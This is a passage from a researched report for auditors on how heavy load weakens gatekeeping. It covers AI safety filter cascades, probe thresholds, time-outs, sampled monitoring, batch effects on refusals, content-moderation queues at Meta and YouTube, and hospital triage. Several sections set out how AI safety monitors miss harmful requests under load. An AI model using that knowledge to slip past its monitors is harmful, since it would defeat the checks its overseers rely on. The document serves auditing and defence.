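Reducing the compute used by the first stage also makes its threshold more important. In an earlier version, the first classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second. It examined every exchange and passed on about 10%, so it accounted for 77% of the total compute. Halving the share it passed on would have saved only about 12%. A probe uses almost no compute, so nearly all of the total goes to the second stage, and halving the share passed on would cut the total almost in half. An operator short of compute therefore has a strong reason to raise the probe's threshold.

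Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses a cascade with two thresholds, described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The cascade accepts a probe's verdict when its score is very low or very high, and sends the uncertain cases in the middle to a language model. With about 8% of cases going to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade made fewer weighted errors than the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. Sending more cases to the language model eventually made the results worse. A fall in the share of cases sent to the language model therefore doesn't prove that the standard has become laxer, and the operator has to measure the effect on errors.

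*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) gives the general rule for such a middle band. If the first classifier gives a case the score *s*, and the cascade passes on every case scored within δ of 0.5, the share passed on is P(|*s* − 0.5| < δ). A smaller δ saves money but leaves more decisions to the cheap first classifier, which misses more. For some tasks, though, the width of the band hardly affected accuracy because the first classifier was well calibrated around 0.5.

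*WebOverlay* (2026) measured a case where it mattered a great deal. The task was harmless, finding pop-ups and banners that cover web pages, but the paper published the full trade-off for a weak first stage. If the second model can examine 8,860 pages a day, the measured trade-off gives these results as traffic grows.

| Pages that day (approx.) | Share the second model can examine | First-stage threshold | Real overlays that reach the second model |
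|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 88.6% | 0.20 | 95.0% |
| 14,200 | 62.6% | 0.30 | 79.0% |
| 19,000 | 46.7% | 0.40 | 69.0% |
| 24,300 | 36.4% | 0.50 | 60.2% |

When traffic nearly doubles, the share of overlays lost at the first stage rises from 5% to 31%. The second model cannot recover them because it never receives them, so testing that model alone would show no change.

A better first stage misses much less while passing on the same share of cases. *Escalate or Close* (2026) studied cascades that pick out suspicious requests to websites for closer investigation. Its main model, working alone, picked out 99% of one family of attacks that was missing from its training data. The model was then placed behind a screen that needed less computing and passed on only a fifth of the traffic. The cascade picked out 19% of the same attacks when the screen was a simple statistical model, 79% when it was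 a stronger language model, and 97% when it was a set of rules that needed no training on attacks. On recent attacks, the cascade with the rules found 73%, while the main model alone found 98%. An operator should therefore test the whole cascade at the share it will pass on during busy periods, and include kinds of cases that are new to the first stage.

These experiments changed the budget or the screen, not the load. Cunningham and colleagues set the first-stage threshold of their earlier cascade to catch the vast majority of known attacks in a test collection, and Kramár and colleagues chose theirs using a validation set separate from their test data. Neither group describes a threshold that rises when servers are busy. Even with a fixed threshold, though, twice as many cases reach the second stage when traffic doubles. If the second stage has no spare capacity, the extra cases wait, some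 time out, and the time-out rule decides them. An auditor should ask whether any software adjusts the threshold and what happens when the second stage's queue is full.

### Smaller models, less reasoning and partial checks

A busy operator could also keep checking every request but use a cheaper model to do it. Results from Kramár and colleagues, who tested how well several Gemini models detect requests for help with cyber-attacks, suggest that this could let through many more harmful requests when prompts are very long. In short prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.6% of harmful requests and the smaller Flash Lite missed 11.4%. In very long prompts, Flash missed 6.1% and Flash Lite missed 55.4%. Flash Lite also wrongly flagged 25.5% of short, legitimate security questions, compared with 14.1% for Flash. A test using only short prompts would have shown little difference between the two models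 in catching harmful requests.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is larger and more expensive than Flash, missed more attacks in all five attack groups but raised fewer false alarms in all four groups of harmless requests. Switching models can therefore make the applied standard stricter or more lenient, regardless of which model costs more.

Providers can also reduce computation by shortening a model's reasoning. Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and an *effort* setting controls how long they spend on it. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company lowered the default effort in Claude Code, its programming tool, from high to medium on March 4, 2026. High effort sometimes took so long that the screen appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much less delay. Users complained that the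 tool had become less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. Claude Code users could choose a different setting, but Fortune (2026) reported that Pro subscribers to some of the company's other products could not.

Some users suspected that Anthropic was saving scarce computing power, but the company denied this, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). The change also applied at all hours, and a message in the product explained it, so it is not an example of silent drift under load, and it did not concern safety verdicts. It is useful to an auditor mainly because the problem was hard to find. Anthropic made two other changes in the same weeks, and each of the three affected different users at different times. At first, Anthropic could not reproduce the complaints through its staff's own use or its tests. One of the other changes, an instruction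 to keep answers short, had passed several weeks of testing before a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one measure.

After an earlier round of complaints, Anthropic wrote that it never reduces model quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load" (quoted in InfoQ, 2025). Its status-page notice, *Model output quality* (2025), ruled out only *intentional* reductions. The difference matters because software that manages load can lower quality by accident. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes a fault that initially sent about 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong group of servers. A routine change to the load balancer, which spreads requests across servers, then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Heavy demand did not cause the fault, but the incident shows that where a request is sent can affect the answer.

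The statement is a company's account of its own service, and it covers the quality of the model's answers but not what happens when a safety filter runs out of time. An auditor who wants to rely on such a promise should ask for one that specifies the filters, their thresholds and their time limits.

An operator could also examine only a sample of the traffic. A monitor that catches 95% of the bad requests it examines will catch 47.5% of all bad requests if it examines a random half of the traffic. Some large services avoid sampling. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a chip for running language models, notes that Anthropic's probe screens all traffic and that OpenAI monitors all use of tools by its Astra model outside the company, which takes significant computing power. The computing power required gives other operators a reason to sample, but doesn't show that they do.

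Coverage can also shrink within a single answer. Filters often check an answer in chunks while the model is still writing it, and the user may be reading the beginning by then. According to *Exstill*, larger chunks either delay the answer or let the user see more of it before the check. An operator who used larger chunks at busy times to reduce the number of checks would expose users to more unchecked text, even if the filter reached the same verdict.

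### How other people's requests change the arithmetic

The last route is through batch size, and it requires no time-out, change of settings or decision by anyone. The chips that run language models are most efficient when they process many requests together in a *batch*, so busy servers tend to use bigger batches. Each request has its own numbers, so in principle the other requests in the batch shouldn't affect its result, but in practice they can change it very slightly because computers round numbers.

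Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts on the left, 1,000 + 4 makes 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last few.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains how load changes the order in which a chip adds numbers. A chip has many cores that work in parallel. With a large batch, each core can compute a whole sum by itself. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and combine the results, which adds the same numbers in a different order.

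A language model's results change because the batch size changes, and from a user's point of view the batch size depends on how many other people are using the service. Many engineers had blamed chance, on the theory that the total depends on which core finishes first. Thinking Machines showed that this explanation was wrong for language models, because their ordinary calculations don't contain a step that depends on which core finishes first. When it repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times at the same batch size, the results were identical to the last digit.

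A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, by giving every possible next token a score. A tiny rounding difference matters only when two tokens are almost tied, but once it changes which token is chosen, the rest of the text can differ too. Thinking Machines asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The model was set to always choose the highest-scoring token, which should have removed all randomness. It produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

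The company then rewrote the calculations so that they add numbers in the same order at every batch size, a property called *batch invariance*. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the system was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved version.

The fix is available in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the feature is still in beta, may reduce performance and works only if the operator switches it on. The developers have tested it on many open models, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama. An operator that buys access to a model from another company generally can't switch it on and would have to ask the provider.

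A model near the line between refusing and complying might change its verdict when the batch size changes. Kadadekar (2026) tested this in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* by giving three small models the same prompts in batches of 1 to 32, with sampling randomness switched off. Automatic scoring showed changes in 0.51% of the verdicts on safety prompts and 0.14% of the answers to knowledge and reasoning questions. Kadadekar then read 63 of the changed cases and found that only 17 were real changes in behaviour. Most of the others were scoring errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as a change. Correcting for these errors lowered the rate for safety prompts to about 0.16%.

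In a larger test of 15 models, the rate ranged from zero to 2.39%. Those figures come from automatic scoring, so they probably include similar errors. Models whose wording changed more between batch sizes also tended to change their refusals more, with a correlation of 0.91. Operators can therefore start by checking whether the wording changes, which is easier than judging whether each response is a refusal.

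To check the cause, Kadadekar reran 55 cases that had changed before. With the standard software 22 changed, and with batch invariance switched on none did. This is good evidence that the order of addition caused these changes, but it comes from three small models on one type of chip, so large commercial models may behave differently.

Kadadekar also recorded the direction of the changes, which helps to separate noise from drift. In the 15-model test, 159 verdicts changed from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. In a smaller experiment that mixed different kinds of requests in one batch, 28 of 31 changes went towards the unsafe answer, but Kadadekar could confirm only 22% of the time that the requests had shared a batch. These results show no consistent direction, so batching looks more like a source of noise than a cause of drift. Telling the two apart for a particular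 system requires running the same cases at different loads.

Most operators should also check batching after the other mechanisms. In the earlier example, a rise in time-outs to 4% added 3.7 percentage points to the share of bad requests missed. Kadadekar's corrected figure for batching is less than a twentieth of that, and it counts changes in both directions. He also found that *quantization*, which saves memory by storing a model's numbers with fewer digits, had much larger effects than batching, and he recommends testing quantization first.

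### What to record for each request

No AI provider appears to have published refusal or flag rates at different levels of load. Kadadekar's experiments come closest, but they took place in a laboratory. Operators can calculate these rates for their own systems if they record enough about each request.

| Where load may enter | What to record | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Whether each check finished, how long it took and what the system did if it didn't finish | Unfinished checks become more common as traffic rises |
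| Cascade | The first-stage score, the threshold in force and whether the second stage examined the case | The threshold rises, or similar scores stop reaching the second stage |
| Model and reasoning | The exact model version, effort setting and group of servers | Busy and quiet hours use different versions or settings |
| Coverage | Whether a monitor examined the request, and how much of the answer the user saw first | The share examined falls, or users see more unchecked text |
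| Batching | The batch size, and whether batch invariance was on | Identical requests get different verdicts |

The first row is the most urgent, and it needs at least three possible results: passed, blocked and not checked. If the log records "passed" whether the filter cleared a request, never reached it or timed out while checking it, nobody can work out the time-out rate later. With a separate result for unfinished checks, an operator can repeat this section's calculation for every hour of the day.

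## Checking what happens to cases that wait for human review

Automated gatekeepers often leave hard cases to people. A fraud monitor sends flagged payments to an investigator, a content filter sends doubtful posts to a moderator, and an AI agent asks its user before deleting a file. The decision then depends partly on how much time those people have. A log may show that the software referred every case it should have, even though nobody reviewed a third of them.

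### When the queue is full

If reviewers cannot keep up and the operator cannot hire more, it has four choices: close some cases without review, let software decide them, ask the reviewers to work faster, or let the cases wait.

Suppose users of a website report 1,200 posts a day, and 120 of those posts break the rules. At their normal pace, reviewers can check 1,000 reports, taken in no particular order, and they recognise 90% of the bad posts they check. If they hurry through all 1,200, they recognise 80%. Software working alone recognises 70%.

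| Choice | Bad posts removed | Bad posts left up | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close 200 reports unreviewed | 90 | 30 | 200 users get no answer from a person |
| Let software decide 200 reports | 104 | 16 | The software removes some harmless posts |
| Hurry through all 1,200 | 96 | 24 | Reviewers misjudge more harmless posts too |
| Let 200 reports wait | 108 eventually | 12 eventually | The queue grows by 200 a day |

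The best choice depends on figures the operator can measure. In this example, hurrying reviewers removes more bad posts than closing reports does, as long as the hurried reviewers recognise more than 75% of the bad posts they see. Letting reports wait is the most accurate option, but after ten such days the queue holds 2,000 reports and a new one takes two days to reach a reviewer. That delay may be acceptable for spam during a short surge, but not for a threat of violence.

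Closing a case unreviewed leaves the earlier decision in place. A platform becomes more lenient if it closes a report about a post, because the post stays up, and stricter if it closes an appeal against a removal, because the post stays down. One setting can have both effects on the same day. As with time-outs in automated filters, an auditor needs to know which outcome stands when nobody completes the check.

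Hurried reviews are the hardest of these responses to detect, because a ten-second review leaves the same log entry as a careful one unless the log records how long the review took. Closures and software decisions usually leave distinct entries.

### How Meta closes reports

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has closed many reports and appeals without a person seeing them. Much of the public evidence comes from the Oversight Board, a body that Meta funds to review its decisions on individual posts. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on posts but not its recommendations.

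The Oversight Board's *Image of gender-based violence* (2023) concerns a Facebook post that mocked a Syrian activist's injuries from a beating. A user reported it three times in February 2023. Meta closed the reports because no reviewer had reached them within 48 hours. Meta told the Board it ranked posts for review partly by how widely they were spreading and how severe it considered the type of violation. This post had about 20,000 views. Once the Board took up the case, Meta agreed that the post broke its rules and removed it.

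When reports expire after 48 hours and reviewers take the highest-ranked first, whether a report gets reviewed depends on how it ranks against the others, as with the bank's rule of flagging the top 200 payments. If reviewers can handle 1,000 reports a day, the lowest-ranked sixth expire when 1,200 arrive each day, and the lowest-ranked 58% expire when 2,400 do.

In a case from Poland, the Oversight Board examined a post that encouraged transgender people to kill themselves. Eleven users had reported it a total of 12 times in April and May 2023. Meta's software sent two of the reports to a person and closed the rest. Meta said the reasons for closing reports included duplication, a low severity score and a low score for how widely the post was spreading.

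More reviewers might not have been enough to get this post removed. Both reports that reached a person cited the rule on suicide and self-injury, and both times the reviewer decided the post could stay. A reviewer who handled a later appeal agreed. Meta told the Board that these decisions fitted a strict reading of its internal guidance. However, no person reviewed any of the reports that cited the hate speech rule, which the Board found the post had also broken.

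Merging duplicate reports saves reviewers' time, but it can discard information. Some of Meta's bullying rules require a report from the person targeted. If the software keeps a stranger's report and drops the target's, a reviewer may leave up a post that breaks the rules. The Board has recommended keeping the report most likely to come from the target. In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta said it was still exploring how to improve this part of its system.

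### A pandemic measure that outlasted the pandemic

When Covid-19 reduced the number of reviewers in 2020, Meta began automatically closing some reports and appeals while keeping open those it considered high-risk. The Oversight Board found that Meta was still doing this in May 2023, when it closed an appeal about an Instagram post denying the Holocaust. Reviewers had already checked the post twice and wrongly left it up.

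The Board recommended that Meta publicly confirm whether it had ended all its pandemic automation. The Board would consider the recommendation carried out once Meta published details of each policy and the date it ended or would end.

In *Holocaust Denial Post*, updated in March 2024, Meta replied that it no longer used automation to make up for the pandemic's shortage of reviewers. It said it had changed the settings but kept the Covid-19 label inside its systems because replacing it would have been technically difficult. Users whose appeals went through this software now saw a message describing a standard decision that the technology had made as intended, instead of one about Covid-19. The reply gave no end date for any of the policies.

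If this account is right, the Board's questions uncovered an outdated label, which could also mislead an auditor reading the same logs. But the reply doesn't show whether more appeals were reaching a person by then. A company can end an emergency policy and keep closing the same kinds of cases without review for another reason. To rule that out, an auditor would compare the share of appeals closed without review before, during and after the emergency.

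Automatic closures continued to appear in the Board's cases. The Oversight Board's *New Decision Addresses Meta’s Rules on Non-Consensual Deepfake Intimate Images* describes a user's report of a fake nude image of an Indian public figure. Meta closed the report after 48 hours, then automatically closed the user's appeal as well. The Board said that even a 48-hour wait could be harmful for such images, and that Meta should assess the risks of closing these appeals automatically. The Board did not yet have enough information to judge Meta's general use of automatic closure.

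By the end of 2025, Meta was ranking content by its severity, spread and likelihood of breaking a rule. The company said it typically had "standardized review time thresholds across all content types", but didn't give their length. It was still considering whether to prioritize appeals that claim an exception to a rule, which the Board had recommended in a 2021 case. Meta also described a company-wide shift from automated detection towards user reports. That makes the queue more important, because a harmful post that software no longer looks for will stay up unless someone reports it and the report is properly checked.

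Two more recent cases show that a report can still fail to reach a person. The Oversight Board's *Non-Public Figures Need More Protection Over Sexualized Deepfakes* describes a sexualised video of a woman that Meta's software picked out in September 2025, the day after a user posted it. The software looks for posts that may harm people and are likely to spread, yet Meta did not prioritise this one for human review. Two users then reported the video and one appealed, but nobody reviewed the appeal.

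The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* concerns a fake video of a Scottish councillor posted in November 2025. She and another user reported it and then appealed, but no person at Meta reviewed either appeal. When the Board raised the case, Meta concluded that the video broke no rules, so an earlier review might not have changed the result. In September 2026 a majority of the Board disagreed and ordered Meta to remove it. Bell (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*, reports that the Board also asked Meta to prioritise AI content when users report it.

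The Board chooses which cases to hear, so its decisions can't be used to estimate how often Meta closes justified reports. They also leave out how long the queue was at the time. They are good evidence that reports went unreviewed, but not that the same reports would have been reviewed in a quieter week. To find out, an auditor would need the number of reports each day and the lowest priority score among those that reached a reviewer.

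### YouTube's choice to remove too much

YouTube also lost reviewers in spring 2020, but it chose the opposite response and let software remove more videos without human review. *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), YouTube's public explanation, says the company knew that some of the removed videos would be harmless. The alternative was to remove only as many videos as its remaining reviewers could check, which would have been accurate but left more harmful videos up.

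YouTube's video removals roughly doubled to 11.4 million in the second quarter of 2020. They more than tripled for violent extremism and child safety, where the company said it had accepted lower accuracy. To try to limit the harm to people who had done nothing wrong, YouTube generally stopped issuing strikes (account penalties) for videos that no person had reviewed, and it put extra resources into appeals.

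The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI* gives the numbers of appeals and reinstated videos, so readers can calculate the success rate of appeals.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | about 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

The success rate of appeals doubled, as one would expect if the software was removing more harmless videos, and YouTube had already said that it was. Without such a statement, an auditor would have to consider other explanations, because the success rate also depends on who appeals and who hears the appeals.

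If a company makes appealing harder or less worthwhile, people with weak cases may give up first, which would raise the success rate of appeals even if the standard for removal hasn't changed. YouTube's decision to issue fewer strikes could have had this effect, since it gave people less reason to contest a removal they knew was fair. But appeals nearly doubled along with removals, so the proportion of people appealing probably changed little. The extra resources for appeals are harder to rule out as a partial cause, because reviewers with more time may find more mistakes.

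The success rate is an even weaker guide to the number of wrongful removals. People appealed against fewer than 3% of removals. If all the removals that nobody appealed were correct, YouTube wrongly removed 161,000 videos, or 1.4% of the total. If they were wrong as often as the appealed ones, it wrongly removed about 5.6 million. The true figure is probably between the two, because people whose videos broke no rules have more reason to appeal. YouTube could have narrowed the range by having people review a random sample of removed videos without time pressure.

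Appeals against removals also provide no information about harmful videos that stay up. If YouTube had removed only the videos its reviewers could check, the success rate of appeals might have stayed at 25% or fallen while users saw more harmful videos.

### When there are fewer appeals to count

If a platform stops taking appeals, there is no appeal success rate to measure. EFF, a digital-rights group, studied Facebook's report on the first half of 2020. In the first quarter, Instagram removed about 440,000 posts as terrorist content. Users appealed against 8,100 of the removals, and Instagram restored 500 posts after appeals and 190 without one. In the second quarter, when there were no appeals, it removed more than 380,000 such posts and restored 70.

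The drop was even sharper for images that Instagram removed as child nudity or sexual exploitation. Users won 16,200 appeals in the first quarter, but Instagram restored only 10 images in the second, even though removals fell by only about half. EFF concluded that many wrongly removed posts had stayed down. That is more plausible than the conclusion that mistakes had almost vanished, which a manager would have reached by counting restored posts as mistakes.

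A company can also look for its own mistakes. Facebook restored 533,000 of the 8.7 million posts it acted on as terrorist content that spring, all without an appeal from a user. In the previous quarter, when appeals were available, it restored 199,200 of 6.3 million. The share restored rose from about 3% to 6%, even though very few users could appeal.

The success rate of appeals can also fall because the people who review them are overloaded. A reviewer with 30 seconds for each appeal may simply confirm the original decision, much as the busy appeal courts Huang studied overturned fewer rulings. Auditors should therefore check how long reviewers spent on each appeal, as well as how many appeals succeeded.

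### When people approve an AI agent's actions

An AI agent that edits files or sends messages may ask its user for permission first. Most requests are harmless, and after approving a few hundred the user may stop reading them. The approval rate is a poor way to check for this.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests a week and five are harmful. A careful user who refuses only those five approves 99.5%, while one who clicks "yes" every time approves 100%. An auditor who doesn't know how many requests were harmful cannot tell from these rates which user was paying attention.

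The time taken for each decision is more useful. Reviewing 1,000 requests takes more than eight hours at 30 seconds each, but only 50 minutes at three seconds each. Someone who approves a 40-line command in three seconds has not read it. A long delay is much weaker evidence that the user did read the request, since they may have been away from the screen. An auditor should therefore count the decisions that were too quick for anyone to have read the request.

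Checking alerts from an AI monitor raises the same difficulty. An analyst can spend five minutes on each alert when she receives 12 an hour, but only one minute when she receives 60. She might dismiss 95% of them in both cases. But in the busy hour she may have no time to open an account's history, and may act only on the alerts that look bad at a glance, so she catches different cases than she would with more time.

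An operator can reduce the number of decisions a user has to make by letting a classifier approve routine requests. Suppose a user rushing through 1,000 requests catches two of the five harmful ones. A classifier then approves 900 of the requests and sends the user the other 100, including four of the harmful ones. With ten times as long for each request, the user catches 90% of those four, an average of 3.6 instead of two. However, the classifier approves the fifth harmful request without human review.

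The benefit depends on how well the classifier selects requests for review. If it sent the user fewer than about 44% of the harmful requests, the user would catch fewer of them than before. The operator can also lose the benefit by giving the user ten agents to supervise instead of one, which brings the total back to 1,000 requests a week. The operator should therefore record the number of decisions per person as well as per agent.

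### Replacing reviewers with language models

Meta is replacing human judgement with software on a much larger scale. Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the company would rely less on outside firms that supply moderators.

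According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which relayed a Financial Times report, language models now handle about half of the requests that once went to human moderators at Meta. The company plans to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. In its tests, the models made 13% fewer mistakes than people and caught 10% more violations.

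Based on these results, the models should reduce the pressure on the queue and improve the average decision. But the results don't show how much time the human reviewers had. A model that beats people who have 20 seconds per post might not beat people who have two minutes. An operator making the same comparison should time the reviewers and test the model against both hurried and unhurried decisions.

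Rushed reviews could also affect the model. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that Meta trained its models partly on reviewers' earlier decisions in appeals. If reviewers rushed some of those decisions, a model trained on them could apply the same rushed standard even when the queue is empty. An operator can reduce this risk by leaving decisions from the busiest periods out of the training data, or by having someone check them first.

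*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that employees told the Guardian some of Meta's remaining teams have only half or two-thirds of their former staff. They also said that the AI systems removed harmless posts and that users found it harder to get mistakes corrected. Queues may not grow if software has taken over enough of the reviewers' work. But difficult cases and appeals may still need people, so an auditor should compare staffing with the work left for human reviewers.

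It is unclear how often a person reviews an appeal. Meta has said that people will still have a role in high-risk decisions such as account appeals, according to OnMSFT. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that wrongly banned users could often appeal only through more AI. The Oversight Board received more than 750 public comments in a case about disabled accounts. Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* quotes the Board as saying that many of the users who commented thought no human had overseen even their appeals.

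Users can't see whether a person or a model decided their appeal, and those with a grievance are the most likely to comment. The operator can answer the question by recording who or what decided each appeal. It should also record which model was used, because if the same one decides both the original case and the appeal, the appeal success rate mostly measures how consistent that model's decisions are.

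### Records to request

An auditor should ask for the same records from a quiet period and a busy one. Suppose a platform with a 48-hour limit provides these figures for two weeks in which its reviewers worked the same total hours.

| | Quiet week | Busy week |
|---|---|---|
| Cases arriving | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Age of the oldest case in the queue | 47 hours | 47 hours |
| Cases closed without review | 1% | 26% |
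| Average time per review | 90 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 20% | 20% |

Waiting times in the queue look acceptable only because the software closes every case at 48 hours, however far behind the reviewers are. The auditor should ask for the waiting times of closed cases as well as open ones, and for the number of closures by reason, type of case and priority score. The record of each closure should also show which decision stayed in force.

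The reviewers handled some of the extra cases by working faster. At 90 seconds per case, they would have reviewed only 9,900 cases in the busy week, and the software would have closed 51% instead of 26%. Whether the faster pace was a good choice depends on how many more mistakes they made. An average can hide very short reviews, so the auditor needs the full distribution of review times for each type of case.

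The steady success rate of appeals is weak evidence that the decisions were equally good. Appeals often arrive a week or more after the decision, so the auditor should group them by the load on the day of the original decision. The auditor should record the load at the time of the appeal hearing in a separate column, since the person who heard the appeal may have been hurried too. The records should also show how many appeals were filed, decided by reviewers and closed by software. If the platform counts automatically closed appeals as unsuccessful, its success rate will fall whenever the queue is full, even if the reviewers are making more mistakes.

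## Measuring the applied standard from past decisions

Past records can show that a gatekeeper admitted a different share of cases in a busy week than in a quiet one, but not directly that it would have treated the same case differently, because most cases arrive only once. An auditor has to compare cases that were alike in every way that should matter but arrived under different loads. Hospitals and courts are good places to do this because they keep detailed records and sometimes become much busier for reasons unrelated to the case at hand.

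### Holding the mix of cases constant

Suppose an intensive-care unit divides the patients referred to it into mild and severe cases.

| | Mild cases | Mild cases admitted | Severe cases | Severe cases admitted | All cases admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low load | 60% | 10% | 40% | 50% | 26% |
| High load | 50% | 8% | 50% | 40% | 24% |

The overall admission rate falls by only 2 percentage points, but a larger share of patients were severe cases when the unit was busy, which alone should have raised the rate. To remove this effect, the auditor applies the high-load admission rates to the low-load mix: 0.6 × 8% + 0.4 × 40% = 20.8%. With the mix held constant, the rate falls from 26% to 20.8%, or 5.2 points, so the change in case mix hid more than half of the fall.

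The auditor could instead apply the low-load rates to the high-load mix, which gives 30%. The actual rate was 24%, a fall of 6 percentage points. Both answers are correct, so the auditor should say which mix they used. Here the adjusted rate falls by a fifth with either mix, because the unit cut both groups' chances by a fifth.

Some of the difference may be due to chance. If the table describes 1,000 patients at each load, the margin of error on the 5.2-point difference is about 3.3 points either way. An auditor needs far more data when the gatekeeper rarely acts. If a fraud monitor flags 1% of payments on quiet days and 0.8% on busy ones, the auditor needs about 35,000 payments at each load for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

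### Comparing many cases at once

Two groups are a crude way to describe patients, but dividing them into fifty would leave too few in each. A *regression* avoids this by fitting one equation to all the cases. For a yes-or-no decision, a common choice is

log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *a* + *b* × severity + *c* × load,

where *p* is the probability of admission. The fraction *p*/(1 − *p*) is the *odds*, so a patient with an 80% chance of admission has odds of 4. The number *c* describes how the odds change with load among patients of equal recorded severity. If it is zero, the records give no sign that the standard moves with load. Researchers usually report an *odds ratio*, the number by which one more unit of load multiplies the odds.

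*High ICU occupancy influences patient disposition from the ED* reports a University of Pennsylvania study of 3,067 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were admitted through the emergency departments of three hospitals, and none needed life support at admission. After adjusting for recorded differences between patients, the researchers found that the odds of going to intensive care were 13% lower for each extra 10 percentage points of intensive-care occupancy (odds ratio 0.87). A patient with a 50% chance of intensive care would have a 47% chance if the unit were 10 points fuller, and a 40% chance if it were 30 points fuller.

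An odds ratio close to 1 can still matter if load varies a lot. *Triage* is the sorting of arriving patients by urgency. *The Effects of Emergency Department Crowding on Triage and Hospital Admission Decisions* examined 65,065 visits to an American emergency department in 2012. Each extra patient in the department multiplied the odds of a high-urgency rating by only 1.011. But the department held about 25 patients at quiet times and 70 at busy ones, a difference that multiplies the odds by about 1.6. For one common type of patient, a white woman aged 18 to 40 with abdominal pain, the estimated probability of a high-urgency rating rose by about half.

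The researchers adjusted for age, sex, race and main complaint, but they excluded patients who walked out. If people with mild problems are more likely to leave a crowded waiting room, the remaining patients would be sicker on busy days, which could explain part of the rise. An auditor of any queue should keep records of abandoned cases for the same reason.

An earlier Australian study found no link between crowding and triage ratings. It counted a weekday as busy if the department had more than 140 visits, so it treated the quietest weekday the same as one with 139 visits. A single cutoff can hide a gradual change, while a linear model can blur a change that happens only near full capacity. Auditors should plot decision rates at several levels of load before choosing a cutoff or a linear model.

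### When crowding leads to more admissions

Crowding can affect some groups more than others. Jung, Kim and colleagues studied 73,776 adults who visited a large Korean emergency department in 2018, in *The effect of overcrowding in emergency departments on the admission rate*. They compared times when the department held 63 to 98 patients with times when it held 12 to 49. Overall, the odds of admission were 28% higher at the crowded times. The increase was 22% for patients at the third of five urgency levels, 29% at the fourth and 95% at the fifth, the least urgent. The odds did not change by a statistically significant amount at the two most urgent levels.

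This pattern fits the usual explanation that doctors with too many patients admit doubtful cases because arranging a safe discharge takes more time and thought. The most urgent patients are rarely doubtful cases. The least urgent should also be clear cases, but Jung and colleagues suggest that many at this hospital had serious long-term illnesses that the urgency scale largely ignores. They did not assess whether each admission was appropriate.

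Emergency doctors thus admitted more patients when they were busy, whereas intensive-care units admit fewer when they are full. Admitting a patient can save an emergency doctor time on a difficult decision, but it uses one of an intensive-care unit's scarce beds. A bank might see both effects if hurried first-line analysts passed on more alerts and an overloaded senior team closed more of them. Its auditor should measure each team's load separately, because the two effects could cancel out in the final decision rate.

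### Severity that the records do not show

Regression can adjust only for differences that someone recorded. Suppose the severe group in the first example contains two kinds of patients that the records don't distinguish, and the unit admits 80% of the critical ones and 20% of the rest. If half of the group is critical at low load, the unit admits 50% of the group. If a third is critical at high load, it admits 40%. These rates match the table, even though the unit applies the same standard to each kind of patient at both loads.

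An auditor can't rule out a hidden change in severity but can calculate how large it would have to be. Here the critical share of the group would have to drop from half to a third. That would be hard to believe if the patients' blood tests, ages and diagnoses were similar at both loads, because hidden severity usually changes along with recorded severity.

More information about each case usually helps, but not if load influenced that information. Emergency doctors call it "triage drift" when a patient's urgency rating changes because the department is crowded. Patients with the same rating are then not equally ill on quiet and busy days, so adjusting for the rating can hide or exaggerate a change in later decisions. In the Korean data, if nurses had moved borderline patients to more urgent levels at crowded times, the patients left at the least urgent level would have been healthier and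 should have needed fewer admissions. Jung and colleagues found more admissions, so this kind of drift doesn't explain their result.

A study by Stelfox and colleagues (2012), summarised in The Hospitalist, shows how a shortage can change who counts as a candidate for intensive care. It followed hospital patients whose condition suddenly worsened. Intensive care admitted 21.4% of them when more than two beds were free, 14.5% when one was free, and 11.6% when none were. Doctors also changed the goals of care, usually to less aggressive treatment, for 14.9% of patients when no bed was free, compared with 8.5% when more than two were.

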